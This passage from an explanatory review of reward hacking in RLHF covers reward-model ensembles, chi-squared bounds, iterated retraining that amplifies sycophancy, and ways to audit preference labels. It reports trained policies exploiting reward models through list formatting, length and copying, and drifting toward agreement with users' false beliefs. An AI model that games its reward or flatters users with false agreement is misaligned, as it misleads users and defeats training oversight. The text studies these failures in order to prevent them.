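The choice of reward-hacking examples also favors unusual text. In both papers, the researchers told GPT-4 to look for common faults such as excessive caution, answers that miss the point, and verbose or repetitive text. A fluent answer that supports a user's false belief fits none of these descriptions. The match between outliers and GPT-4's verdicts is good evidence that the alarm catches conspicuous faults, but it provides little evidence about plausible errors.

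Compression does not filter out a systematic error either, because the training objective treats a feature as relevant if it predicts the raters' choices. Miao and colleagues deliberately mislabeled 25% of the pairs to simulate disagreement among annotators. The policy trained against their model kept improving, while the one trained against an ordinary reward model eventually got worse. But they describe the wrong labels as noise, and the experiment did not include mistakes that favor a particular kind of answer.

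In an ordinary reward model, outliers are more scattered and don't reliably indicate reward hacking. To use this method, developers would need to train one of the compressed models as a monitor, even if they used another model for the reward.

### When reward models agree

An *ensemble* is a group of reward models that score the same response. The models may differ in their random starting values, their earlier training on web text or the order of their training examples. If the preference data leave a score uncertain, the models may give different scores, and their disagreement serves as a warning. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) trained ten small scoring layers on top of one language model with the same preference data, and found that they still disagreed about the same pairs.

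Disagreement only reveals errors that differ between models. Suppose each judge's error is the sum of a shared part c and an individual part u, all independent of one another. For J judges whose individual parts vary equally, Afrin and Shihab derive:

variance of the average score's error = Var(c) + Var(u) / J

expected disagreement = Var(u) · (J − 1) / J

The error that the judges share, c, makes their average score less accurate but does not affect how much they disagree. For example, if five judges have Var(c) = 1 and Var(u) = 0.1, where u is each judge's independent error, the average score has an error variance of 1.02 and the disagreement is 0.08. If the judges instead share no error and Var(u) = 1, the error variance is only 0.2 but the disagreement is 0.8, so a developer who relied on disagreement would trust the less accurate panel.

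Reward models trained on the same labels share the systematic errors in those labels. In the antibiotics example, five reward models that fitted the data well would all score agreeing answers about a point higher, even with different random seeds, because they would learn from the same raters' choices.

*Wrong Together* (2026) studied a related setting, in which language models simulate human users, and found that 58% of the variance in the models' errors was shared across them. Disagreement between the models still helped identify invalid estimates of differences, as opposed to absolute levels. A randomly chosen invalid estimate had more disagreement than a valid one about 87% of the time. But keeping only the 80% of differences with the least disagreement reduced the invalid share from 63.7% to just 54.8%, so fairly low disagreement did not ensure accuracy.

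### The exploits that an ensemble shared

Researchers at Google tested whether ensembles of reward models could prevent reward hacking (*Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023). They trained the language model T5 from scratch five times at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed. They then turned each copy into a reward model five times, again with different seeds. This gave them 25 reward models of each size for each of three tasks: conversation with an assistant, summarizing Reddit posts, and writing summaries consistent with a news article.

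These reward models had nearly the same held-out accuracy. The largest ones averaged 69.2% on the assistant task, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points. Yet two reward models built on different copies of T5 disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 answers was best. Their rankings of Reddit summaries diverged further as training moved the policy away from its starting point. Disagreement between reward models was therefore a good indicator of distribution shift, unlike held-out accuracy.

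Combining five reward models also improved the results. With the largest reward models, the summaries chosen by best-of-N beat the starting policy's summaries in 90% of comparisons when the five came from different copies of T5, 87.3% when they shared a copy, and 85.3% when only one reward model was used. A larger T5 model trained on the same preference data was used to judge these comparisons.

That judge may have shared some of the reward models' mistakes. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore also used PaLM 2, a language model that had not seen those preference labels, as a second judge. With PaLM 2, they found more cases where further reinforcement learning made the policy worse. They concluded that an evaluator trained on the same preference data as the reward model can overestimate a policy's quality.

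They also identified five exploits by hand, and ensembles prevented none of them because the members rewarded the same features.

| Exploit | Training data | After reinforcement learning | Likely source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers formatted as lists | About 8% of both preferred and rejected answers | About 50% of answers | Extrapolation that the models shared |
| Longer Reddit summaries | Preferred summaries slightly longer | Length doubled | A slight tilt in the labels, extended beyond the data |
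| More copying from the Reddit post | Preferred summaries copied slightly more | Measured overlap with the post doubled | A slight tilt in the labels, extended beyond the data |
| Shorter news summaries | Labels for whether one text follows from another, with no preferences between summaries | Length fell rapidly | A reward that covered only factual consistency |
| Fewer numbers in news summaries | The same labels | Share of numbers fell rapidly | A reward that covered only factual consistency |

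Eisenstein and colleagues attribute the agreement among ensemble members to extrapolation. Ensembles tend to estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between preferred and rejected answers, but to be overconfident far from the training data. Optimization can push responses into regions where every member makes the same wrong guess. This explanation supports the view that reward hacking happens off-distribution, and they emphasize that the trained policies' outputs differed dramatically from the preference data.

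The list exploit fits their explanation best. If lists are equally common among preferred and rejected answers, then an answer with a list won about as often as it lost against an answer without one, so the labels didn't favor lists overall. This isn't conclusive, because rounding to 8% could hide a small imbalance, and *From Lists to Emojis* found that adding pairs favoring lists to 0.7% of the data could create a strong preference. An even record would also hide a real preference for lists if the answers containing them were worse in other ways.

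Length and copying are mixed cases. The labels slightly favored both, but the trained policy's summaries were much longer than even the preferred ones. The bias in the labels could have started the change, and shared extrapolation could have increased it. Nobody checked whether the raters were wrong to prefer the longer summaries, which may have covered more of the post.

The labels for the news summaries could all have been correct. A short summary with no figures makes fewer claims that could be wrong, so writing one is an easy way to earn a reward for consistency. The problem is what the reward leaves out, as with Skalse and colleagues' cleaning robot.

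So none of the five is a clear case of systematic label error on typical answers. They show that reward models can agree on a mistake even when they did not learn it from their labels. Developers cannot tell from agreement within an ensemble whether its members learned accurate labels, learned the same bad labels or made the same wrong guess.

### Errors from thin data

Some reward errors come with a warning sign because they result from having too few labels. In *Sail into the Headwind*, Rashidinejad and Tian (2024) study two such errors. A poor response may look good because it happened to win one of its few comparisons, or a good response may look poor because it happened to lose. They assume that raters' choices follow the true reward under the Bradley-Terry rule, so every mistake is due to chance.

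For example, if one response is truly a point worse than another and the data contain just one comparison between them, there is a 27% chance that the label favors the worse response. With 101 comparisons, the chance that the worse response wins a majority is less than one in a million.

Rashidinejad and Tian prove that a single misleading label can do lasting harm to DPO and several related methods. In one example, with three possible responses and true rewards between 0 and 1, the trained policy has at least a 10% chance of falling more than 0.15 short of the best available policy, even though more than half of the data cover the best response. In another, the starting policy is already the best one, and training makes it worse because a good response was rare in the data and lost by chance. Staying close to the starting policy doesn't reliably prevent either failure.

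*Pessimism* is a common remedy for thin data. It lowers a response's reward in proportion to how uncertain the estimate is, so a policy gains little from a high score based on one lucky comparison. Rashidinejad and Tian's method combines a form of pessimism with gradual changes to labels that the data support poorly. Its largest gains over DPO were 13 points on AlpacaEval 2.0 and 11.5 points on Arena-Hard, two benchmarks in which a language model compares answers.

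Pessimism offers little protection when a mistaken preference has plenty of data behind it. In the antibiotics example, the estimated lead for agreement is one point, and its standard error with n mixed pairs is about:

1 / √(n × 0.73 × 0.27)

A cautious developer might subtract two standard errors from the lead. With 100 mixed pairs, this reduces the lead from 1 point to 0.55, but with 10,000 pairs it reduces the lead only to about 0.95. Collecting more labels reduces the reward model's uncertainty about a wrong preference, so the pessimistic correction shrinks. Rashidinejad and Tian designed their method to learn effectively from well-covered responses, even those far from the starting policy, which makes sense only if the labels are right.

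This kind of correction assumes that the expected size of the reward error is no greater than some function of the measured uncertainty. Singha (2026) states this assumption in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, where the measured uncertainty combines disagreement among models with disagreement among annotators. Singha's method reduced reward hacking by up to 93.6% in simple grid-world tasks, but the annotators were simulated, and the tests of unreliable feedback added random noise to their ratings rather than a shared bias.

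Disagreement among raters can draw attention to some systematic errors. If a share p of raters choose one of two answers, the variance of their choices is p(1 − p), which is highest, at 0.25, when they are evenly split. If 73% mistakenly choose the agreeing answer, the variance is still 0.20, so a method that discounts contested labels would weaken that preference. It would weaken a correct preference held by 73% just as much. If 95% make the same mistake, the variance falls to 0.05, so the method discounts the most widely shared mistakes least.

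## How far a shared bias can carry a policy that stays close to its data

Even when a reward error goes undetected, a policy that stays close to the base policy can do only limited damage by exploiting it. The limit is tight for behavior that the base policy almost never shows, but much looser for behavior that was already common. It can also change when developers train in several rounds.

### A ceiling on the damage

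Let e be the amount by which the proxy reward for a response exceeds its true reward, and let L be the response's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the base policy. If the average of e grows during training, that part of the gain in proxy reward isn't real. The growth is:

growth in average error = E₀[(L − 1)(e − ē)] ≤ √(E₀[(L − 1)²] · Var₀(e))

E₀ and Var₀ are the average and variance over the base policy's responses, and ē is the average error there. The equality holds because an average over the new policy is an average over the base policy with each response weighted by L. The inequality is the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, which limits how large the average of a product can be. The quantity E₀[(L − 1)²] is the *chi-squared divergence*, or χ², which is the average squared proportional change in a response's probability. So:

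growth in average error ≤ √(χ² · Var₀(e))

If the proxy reward rises by 1 point and this ceiling is 0.6, the true reward must have risen by at least 0.4 points. But to compute the ceiling, a developer has to know how much the error varies, which requires some measure of the true reward.

### Proxies that correlate with the true reward

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) builds its definition of reward hacking around a guarantee of this kind. The proxy must have a positive correlation r with the true reward over the base policy's behavior, and reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for that proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. Under Skalse and colleagues' definition, by contrast, almost every imperfect proxy is hackable.

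In one example, a traffic simulator uses average speed as a proxy for short commutes. The two are correlated as long as cars drive roughly as people do. A policy trained to maximize average speed made its cars block the on-ramps, so that highway traffic flowed freely while the cars on the ramps waited indefinitely. Human drivers hardly ever do this, so penalizing behavior that is unlikely under the base policy discourages it.

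With each reward measured in standard deviations under the base policy, Laidlaw and colleagues prove:

gain in true reward ≥ (1/r) · [gain in proxy reward − √((1 − r²) · χ²)]

They therefore recommend penalizing the square root of χ² instead of the KL divergence. KL averages ln L over the new policy's responses, while χ² averages L itself and subtracts 1. A response that becomes a thousand times as likely contributes about 7 to the average of ln L and 1,000 to the average of L, before weighting by how often the new policy gives it.

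The RLHF experiment used a small reward model as the proxy and a larger one as the true reward. The base policy scored 16.37 on the larger model. Training without a penalty lowered the score to 9.16, while the best KL penalty raised it to 16.81 and the best χ² penalty to 16.94. Both penalties clearly prevented the collapse, but the difference between them is smaller than the standard deviation of the KL results over five random seeds (0.27), so the case for χ² in language models depends more on the theory. The experiment also can't detect a bias that the two reward models share.

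The advantage was clearer in a simulator where a policy gives insulin to diabetic patients over many steps. Limiting how far each dose could move from the base policy's usual doses did not improve on the base policy, because small changes in dose added up to very different glucose levels. Limiting how far the whole distribution of glucose levels and doses could move worked much better. The two limits are the same for a chatbot that gives a single answer, because it does not move through a sequence of states.

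Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, train a policy to do as well as possible on the worst reward that still has correlation r with the proxy. If G is the gain in proxy reward, in standard deviations as before, their guarantee is:

gain in true reward ≥ r · G − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − G²)

Subtracting G² limits the penalty to movement that the gain in proxy reward doesn't account for. Across several simulators and an RLHF task, their policies did better than Laidlaw and colleagues' on worst-case reward and were competitive on the true reward. The advantage on worst-case reward is partly to be expected, since they trained for it.

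They also found that policies trained with the earlier method still sometimes reached situations that the base policy never did. That method estimates L with a separate network, which had too little training to recognize such situations reliably.

Both methods need a value for r, which nobody can measure without the true reward. Liu, Sun and Zheng tried several values and kept the one with the best worst-case result. For RLHF, that value was 0.4. They point out that the earlier work used the true reward to choose its setting, which a developer can't do in practice.

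### What the ceiling allows

In the antibiotics example with a 60/40 preference and β = 5, agreement with the user's false belief rises from 30% to 76%. No response becomes more than about 2.6 times as likely as before, and χ² is only about 1.03.

Suppose a correction is truly worth one point more than an agreeing answer. The proxy scores agreement 0.405 points higher, so its error is 1.405 points larger for agreeing answers than for corrections. Three quarters of the answers are now sycophantic. The bound allows the average error to grow by at most 0.65 points, and it grows by exactly that much, because the average proxy reward rises by 0.19 and the average true reward falls by 0.46.

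Even complete sycophancy would not move the policy far from its data. If agreeing answers start at 30%, they can become at most 3.3 times as likely, which gives a χ² divergence of 2.33. A limit tight enough to prevent this would also prevent most useful changes in how often the policy gives common answers.

For rare behavior the ceiling is much more useful. If the base policy shows some behavior with probability p, the new policy can show it with probability at most:

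p + √(p(1 − p) · χ²)

The table shows this limit for the χ² in the example, next to the most that the same policy's KL divergence of 0.46 nats would allow.

| Rate under the base policy | Highest rate with χ² = 1.03 | Highest rate with KL = 0.46 nats |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 76% | 76% |
| 1% | 11% | 21% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3.3% | 12% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 4.7% |

The χ² limit therefore rules out a policy that mostly produces something the base policy almost never did, such as gibberish or instructions for a disaster. A policy within the limit could still produce such responses occasionally, and some are harmful enough to matter even at one in a thousand. Their large errors would also raise the ceiling by increasing Var₀(e).

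The guarantees about correlated proxies have another gap, because they apply to averages over all prompts. On the antibiotics question alone, the proxy and the true reward have a correlation of −1, so the proxy would not qualify as one there. A developer who measures correlation over a whole dataset may never notice this negative correlation.

Suppose that raters favor the better answer on 90% of prompts and a false, agreeable one on the other 10%, always by 60 to 40. The base policy gives the favored answer 30% of the time on every prompt. A good answer is worth 1 point and a bad one 0. The proxy's overall correlation with the true reward is fairly high, at 0.77. Optimizing with β = 5 raises the average true reward from 0.34 to 0.71. Laidlaw and colleagues' formula guarantees a gain of at least 0.23, and the later formula guarantees 0.37, which is the actual gain. By their definition, no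 reward hacking has occurred, but the average true reward on the 10% of prompts where the raters were wrong has fallen from 0.70 to 0.24.

At each theory's recommended penalty strength, both methods would go further and give the favored answer every time. That would be the right policy if only the average mattered, since the average true reward would reach 0.90. But every answer would be false on the prompts where raters prefer false answers.

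### When each round starts from the last

Developers often collect new labels on the trained policy's answers and train again. Suppose the new raters have the same 60/40 preference for agreement, and each round starts from the previous policy and penalizes distance only from that policy. Then each round multiplies the odds of agreement by 7.6.

| Policy | Agreeing answers | KL from the previous policy | KL from the original base policy | Mixed pairs in a random sample |
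|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original base policy | 30% | – | 0 | 42% |
| After round 1 | 76% | 0.46 nats | 0.46 nats | 36% |
| After round 2 | 96% | 0.15 nats | 1.01 nats | 7% |
| After round 3 | 99.5% | 0.02 nats | 1.17 nats | 1% |

Each step is smaller than the one before, so a developer who tracks only the distance from the previous policy would think that training was converging. But by the third round, as the last column shows, the new data contain almost none of the mixed pairs from which a reward model could learn to favor corrections. Better-informed raters who joined at that point would have few chances to correct the bias.

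In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) prove a general version of this result for models retrained on user-selected samples of their own output. If users choose from many candidates each time, t rounds of retraining have the same effect as one round of RLHF with t times the tilt strength. In the long run, the model produces only the outputs with the highest reward.

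Repeated selection can amplify a feature that nobody selected for. In one experiment, researchers trained an image generator on ten kinds of picture, then repeatedly retrained it on outputs that an image classifier could label with confidence. The selection rule did not mention any kind of picture, but the classifier was more confident about some kinds than others, and the mix grew steadily more uneven. OpenAI's goblins spread partly through a similar loop, when the company reused its models' answers as training examples.

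The climb from 30% to 96% requires that the reward depend only on agreement, that the optimization be exact, and that the raters' preference stay the same. The last assumption is doubtful because labels may shift systematically with a rater's state during the work, a possibility that *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers.

The starting point of each round matters most. If developers restart from the original base policy every time and penalize distance from it, the same raters produce 76% agreement after every round, so fresh labels leave the bias unchanged.

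### What interrupts the sequence

Different raters can stop or reverse the climb. If the second group prefers corrections by 60 to 40, one round at the same strength brings agreement back from 76% to 30%. A smaller change can stop it. If experts who choose the correction 95% of the time supply 18% of the labels on mixed pairs, and ordinary raters supply the rest, the two answers win equally often, so the labels don't train the reward model to favor either. Agreement then stays at 76%, because a neutral reward doesn't undo the earlier round.

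Developers can also mix outside data into each round. Ferbach and colleagues prove that this can keep the model within a fixed distance of the outside data, and in their image experiment it kept the mix of pictures roughly even. How much it helps depends on what the outside data contain. Suppose that in the antibiotics example, half of each round's training answers come from the original base policy and half are selected by raters, whose selection multiplies the odds of agreement by 7.6. Agreement then levels off at about 61%. If the outside half is all checked corrections instead, agreement levels off at 42%, still above the original 30%.

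Raters may also tire of a habit once they see it everywhere. If their preference for agreement faded to 50/50, the climb would stop, and if they came to prefer corrections, it would reverse. But people can also get used to a model's habits. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a model in which users' preferences drift toward whatever they are shown. It cites experiments in which biased writing assistants changed users' opinions on the subject they were writing about.

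When such a model is retrained only on outputs that users select, it can end up producing only one kind of output, which could be any kind. The proof covers cases in which one kind already makes up most of the output and users' preferences lean toward it, so it doesn't show that a slight advantage is always enough. If each round includes enough outside data, the model and its users settle at the same outcome wherever they started. Wei and colleagues treat the choice of that data as a design problem, since data that preserve more variety may cost more to collect.

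### Whether fresh labels correct a shared bias

Optimists expect errors on ordinary answers to stay mild, because a policy near its base policy can't do anything very strange. They also expect developers to correct a habit with new labels once it becomes obvious. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* partly supports this view by describing biases toward length and formatting as easier to detect and reduce than sycophancy.

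Experiments on repeated training also give it some support. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, trained a small language model for four rounds, with new preference labels each time. In the first round, the true reward collapsed once the policy had moved more than about 200 nats from its starting point. By the fourth round, the reward models had improved enough to prevent this. However, gains shrank after three rounds, and a small gap between the proxy and the true reward remained.

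The most reliable method was to restart from the original model each time and train the reward model on all labels collected so far. When Wolf and colleagues instead continued from the latest policy, it exploited the reward again in the second round and never recovered.

The experiment's labels came from a larger reward model that stood in for human raters and also supplied the true reward, so the rater was always right about which answer had the higher true reward. New labels could therefore correct the smaller reward models wherever they differed from the rater, but the experiment couldn't test what happens when the rater is wrong. The failures also occurred hundreds of nats from the starting point, while the antibiotics example needs less than half a nat.

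The opposing view is that the same judges cannot correct errors they don't notice. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends collecting new data in rounds when unusual outputs appear during training. When raters prefer fluent wrong answers, it instead recommends fact-checking, expert labels and access to sources.

Shapira and colleagues likewise see sycophancy as a property of people's preferences more than a failure of reward modeling. They take this as support for feedback based on explicit rules or oversight by other models. Either would help only if the rules or models did not share the raters' mistake.

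In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) studied biases that accompany good answers. They found that repeated rounds with restarts from the original model reduced the amplification of these biases but made responses worse.

The first view is stronger for habits that become more noticeable as they grow, and the second for mistakes about facts. Raters who slightly prefer longer answers may object when every answer is three pages long, and ChatGPT's users did complain once GPT-4o flattered them enough. But a rater who believes that antibiotics cure the flu has no reason to object when the share of answers containing that claim rises from 30% to 96%, because raters judge one pair at a time and each such answer looks as sensible to them as before.

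Wolf and colleagues' design could test this directly with a simulated rater that has a known mistake and a second model, without that mistake, to judge the results. The calculation above predicts that the mistaken behavior would stay at the same raised level if each round restarts from the original model, but keep rising if each round continues from the previous one.

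## Finding errors that look typical

As the two-worlds example showed, finding a systematic label error takes information that the preference data don't contain. This information can come from a researcher who decides that some feature should not affect the score, from a small set of carefully checked labels, from records of raters' working conditions, or from sources that raters consult as they judge.

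### Contrast pairs

A *contrast pair* is two versions of a response that have the same content but differ in one feature, such as length. If a reward model scores them differently, it is reacting to that feature. The researcher decides that the feature shouldn't matter, as was done for word overlap in HANS.

*RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) explains why the mean reward gap between existing responses with the feature and those without it can mislead, although it is simpler to compute. If the negative film reviews in a dataset also contain more typos, a reward model that penalizes typos will appear to penalize negative reviews. The gap still predicts what weak optimization will do, but a developer who wants to repair the reward model needs to know which feature causes the scores.

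Researchers usually have a language model write the second version, with instructions to change only one thing, but the model often changes other things too. Reber and colleagues demonstrated this with a feature that should not affect the score, namely whether a film review begins with a vowel. They took a review that began with a vowel, added typos, and had GPT-4o rewrite it to begin with a consonant, then rewrite the result to begin with a vowel again.

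| Version | First letter | Typos | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original with added typos | Vowel | Many | −7.6 |
| Rewrite | Consonant | None | −5.6 |
| Rewrite of the rewrite | Vowel | None | −5.6 |

Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that an opening vowel costs two points. Comparing the two rewrites gives the right answer, zero, because GPT-4o had corrected the typos in both. RATE therefore leaves the original out of the comparison. For responses that have the feature, it estimates the effect as:

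average of [r(rewrite with the feature restored) − r(rewrite with the feature removed)]

For responses that lack the feature, the first rewrite adds it and the second removes it. Reber and colleagues prove that the unwanted changes cancel on average if the rewriting model is equally likely to make them whether it is adding or removing the feature, and if their effect on the reward does not depend on whether the feature is present.

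To test RATE, Reber and colleagues took reviews that began with a vowel and added typos to a growing share of their words. The mean reward gap and the single-rewrite estimate fell further below zero as the typos increased, while RATE's estimate stayed close to zero. On several leading reward models, the estimated effect of length was also much smaller with RATE than with the mean reward gap. Reber and colleagues suggest that reported length bias may be mainly an artifact of the simpler comparison. Optimization could still make answers longer if longer answers tend to contain something else that the reward model favors. The researchers acknowledge that they don't know how an effect on the score carries over to a trained model's behavior.

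Contrast pairs work less well when the feature is part of the content. If a user believes that antibiotics treat flu, an answer that agrees instead of correcting them is false. Comparing the two answers shows which one the reward model prefers, but someone still has to know which one is right.

Human votes can't always reveal a reward model's errors. Bharadwaj and colleagues used RATE's double rewriting to build pairs of responses, then compared reward models' choices with people's. The comparison showed that the models overvalued jargon, but it would not expose a bias toward flattery that the models and people share.

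Someone also has to suspect a feature before testing it. In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained language models to suggest features when shown two responses and told which one a reward model had scored higher. They tested each suggestion by adding the feature to the lower-scoring response, which should raise its score, and removing it from the higher-scoring one, which should lower its score. A rewriting model that improves every text it edits would tend to fail the second test, so requiring both gives some protection against unwanted changes.

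For one reward model, 35.6% of GPT-4o's suggestions passed both tests. The best of the trained models reached 48.4%, so more than half of its plausible explanations still failed. To look for biases, He and colleagues then had to judge which features seemed unrelated to quality, because they could not tell this from the scores alone.

### Auditing the preference data

Auditing the preference data before training a reward model can reveal what raters reward. Sharma and colleagues did this with 23 features they had chosen in advance. In *What's In My Human Feedback?* (2026), Movva, Milli and colleagues developed a way to discover the features automatically.

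The researchers first convert each answer in a pair into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtract one embedding from the other. A small neural network called a *sparse autoencoder* then learns to reconstruct these differences from 32 features, using only about four for each pair. To find out what a feature means, the researchers have a language model read five pairs in which the feature is strong and describe how the answers differ. A second language model uses that description to label 300 other pairs, and the researchers keep the feature only if the labels match its values better than chance.

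Finally, they estimate how each feature affects the raters' choices:

P(rater prefers A to B) = σ(a + b·z + c·ℓ)

Here z is the strength of the feature in the pair, ℓ is the difference in word count, and a, b and c are numbers fitted to the labels. Including ℓ separates the feature's effect from the effect of length. The table shows some of the features found in five datasets, with the change in an answer's chance of winning for each.

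| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Refuses the user's request | −31 points |
| Chatbot Arena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 points |
| Community Alignment | Emphasizes sustainability | −34 points |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 points |
| PRISM | Asserts definite opinions instead of staying neutral | −8 points |
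| Reddit | Gives a definite, unqualified answer | +8 points |

The features capture much of what is predictable about the labels. On average they predicted raters' choices with an AUC of 0.672, compared with 0.766 for a reward model and 0.5 for guessing. Some raters in Community Alignment explained their choices in writing. A language model judged that 60.4% of these explanations matched at least one feature active in the pair being rated, compared with 33.3% for randomly chosen inactive features.

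These numbers don't show which preferences are errors. Movva and colleagues read the examples behind the penalty for sustainability and concluded that the answers had brought it up where it was irrelevant. Indifference to the environment is a less likely explanation, since 75% of the raters described their politics as center or left-leaning. The labels were therefore reasonable, but a reward model could wrongly extend the penalty to questions where sustainability matters.

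The audit found Chatbot Arena's penalty for refusals, but the researchers had to judge whether it was a mistake, because it might likewise have reflected annoyance at needlessly cautious answers. In the pairs where the feature was strongest, one answer had correctly refused a toxic request, the other had often complied, and the raters overwhelmingly preferred the less safe answer. The researchers decided this was a mistake, reversed the labels on 1,000 of these pairs, and trained a reward model on the result. Its accuracy on the safety questions of RewardBench 2 rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, where guessing would give 25%, with no clear loss on other questions.

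The method would miss most factual errors. Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics problems, partly because embeddings are unlikely to represent whether an answer is correct. On the antibiotics question, an audit might show that raters favor agreement, but not that the user was wrong. It would also miss any trait that both answers in every pair share, since raters could never choose an answer without it.

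*Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) instead looks for a short list of written principles that lets a language model reproduce the raters' choices. In Movva and colleagues' own comparison, their method found more than 1.5 times as many statistically significant preferences, and the list of principles missed the unsafe preferences in Chatbot Arena. Principles that reproduce the labels well will also reproduce their mistakes, so a person has to judge the principles too.

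### Influence functions

A small set of trusted labels can help to find suspicious ones in a much larger dataset. *Influence functions* estimate how a reward model's performance on the trusted pairs would change if one training pair counted slightly more. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, compute this for each training pair d:

influence(d) = −∇L(trusted pairs)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇ℓ(d)

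ℓ(d) is the reward model's error on the training pair, and L is its total error on the trusted pairs. Each gradient, written ∇, describes how an error changes as the model's parameters change. H describes how strongly the rest of the training data resists such changes. If the influence is positive, giving the pair more weight would make the reward model worse on the trusted pairs, so the pair's label is suspect.

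The exact calculation is impractical for a large model. Min and colleagues approximated H and compressed each gradient from 42 million numbers to 65,000, which let them process 100,000 pairs in about 11 hours.

They built two trusted sets from HH-RLHF. One contained 2,629 pairs whose preferred answer was both helpful and short. The other contained 171 pairs whose preferred answer was helpful and objective, without flattery. They then planted errors in a set of 15,000 training pairs by reversing 6.56% of the labels to favor longer answers, or 4.17% to favor more sycophantic ones.

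Influence functions ranked the planted errors above other labels with an AUC of 0.80 for length and 0.71 for sycophancy. Methods that measured a training pair's distance from the trusted pairs scored 0.53 to 0.58, barely better than guessing, as one would expect when mislabeled pairs look like all the others.

The choice of trusted pairs determines what the method finds. When the researchers used pairs whose preferred answers were long, the AUC for planted length errors fell to 0.20, so the method rated the planted errors as *less* suspicious than the other labels. With trusted pairs from a different dataset, HelpSteer2, the AUC was 0.62. The number of pairs mattered less, since 50 well-chosen pairs were enough to detect either bias.

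Min and colleagues also applied the method to the original HH-RLHF labels, without planting any errors. For each trusted set, they took the 100 most suspicious pairs and 100 random ones. Four annotators, two of whom were authors, chose the more helpful and honest answer in each pair without knowing the original label. The table compares their choices with the original labels.

| Trusted set | Pairs checked | Original label wrong | Original label right | Tie |
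|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short answers | 100 most suspicious | 47 | 38 | 15 |
| Short answers | 100 random | 13 | 69 | 18 |
| Objective answers | 100 most suspicious | 55 | 36 | 9 |
| Objective answers | 100 random | 33 | 59 | 8 |

Both differences between suspicious and random pairs are too large to be due to chance. This is the most direct evidence that such a method can find errors in real preference labels. But a label counted as "wrong" if the annotators, who were not specialists checking facts, preferred the other answer. The rates for the two random groups, 13% and 33%, also differ more than two samples of the same labels normally would. The groups came from separately constructed training sets, and the annotators may have applied different standards.

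A developer who used this method as a filter would still have to review the flagged labels. More than a third of the original labels in each suspicious group were correct, so reversing every label in the group would have introduced new errors.

Influence functions would miss a mistake that also appears in the trusted set, or one that is unrelated to the examples in that set. Fifty pairs with short, accurate answers about cooking would do little to expose the raters' belief about antibiotics. To find that error, the people who assemble the trusted pairs would have to include medical questions and know the answers.

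### Records of raters' working conditions

Raters might also judge differently when they are tired or distressed. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* proposes an audit for this possibility. Its hypothesis is that people who work under sustained strain come to prefer answers that offer immediate, unconditional emotional support. If a share f of labels comes from raters in that state, and the state raises their probability of choosing the supportive answer by δ, then:

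overall probability = usual probability + f·δ

In the paper's illustration, 20% of labels come from strained raters and δ is 15 percentage points, so an even contest becomes 53 to 47. Under the Bradley-Terry rule, this adds about 0.12 points to the supportive answer's lead. If nothing else affects the reward, optimization with β = 5 would raise the share of supportive answers from 30% to 44%.

The audit uses information outside the labels, such as timestamps, rater identities, time on task and how many distressing prompts a rater has recently seen. If preferences drift with these conditions while the questions and instructions stay the same, that is evidence that the labels depend on more than the answers. This drift is harder to measure when raters share a workplace, because their judgments may be correlated. For example, if judgments within groups of 200 raters have a correlation of 0.1,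 then 1,000 raters provide only about as much information as 48 independent ones.

Nobody has yet reported using this framework on real preference data. The paper offers a hypothesis, a protocol and a plan for a pilot study. Most of the evidence it cites about psychological strain comes from content moderation and safety labeling, not from people choosing between answers.

The companies that hold detailed records of raters' work rarely publish them, so the planned pilot would examine models' answers instead. It would give 200 prompts, some about grief or loneliness and some neutral, to three saved versions of Tülu 3. Researchers would measure how early and how often the answers validate the user's feelings, and how often they suggest a next step. The pilot could show that preference training had changed the answers' emotional style, but not that the raters' condition was responsible.

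Even with full records, the audit would miss a mistake that raters make in every condition. A rater who believes antibiotics cure the flu believes it as firmly at the start of a shift as at the end. A drift in preferences also wouldn't show whether the earlier or later judgments were better.

### Helping raters judge better

Developers can also give raters the missing information before they choose. In Liu, Zeng and colleagues' experiment, annotators improved the reward model far more when they could use search engines and other tools. But tools are less likely to correct a belief that feels too obvious to check.

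*Critique-assisted rating* is meant to prompt such checks. A language model points out possible faults in the answers before the rater chooses between them. Checking one named claim is easier than searching a whole answer for errors. On the antibiotics question, 73% of raters chose the answer that agreed with the user. If a third of them switched after reading in a critique that a virus causes flu, that share would fall to 49%, and the reward model would learn a slight preference for the correction. If the critique instead supported the user's belief and a third of the other raters switched, the share would rise to 82%.

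The second outcome is a real possibility because language models have their own biases. The models that Bharadwaj and colleagues used as judges chose flattering answers much more often than people did, and a critic with the same tendency could make the labels worse. In Min and colleagues' test with planted errors, influence functions caught 5.3% more of the length errors and 14.8% more of the sycophancy errors than GPT-4o did at the same rate of false alarms. GPT-4o had to read each pair and choose the more helpful answer, much as a rater does.

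A helper may also have learned its preferences from an earlier model or from similar raters. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* notes that GPT-4o supplied both example answers and preference judgments for Tülu 3. A bias in GPT-4o's judgments could therefore have entered Tülu 3's training even if no human made a new mistake.

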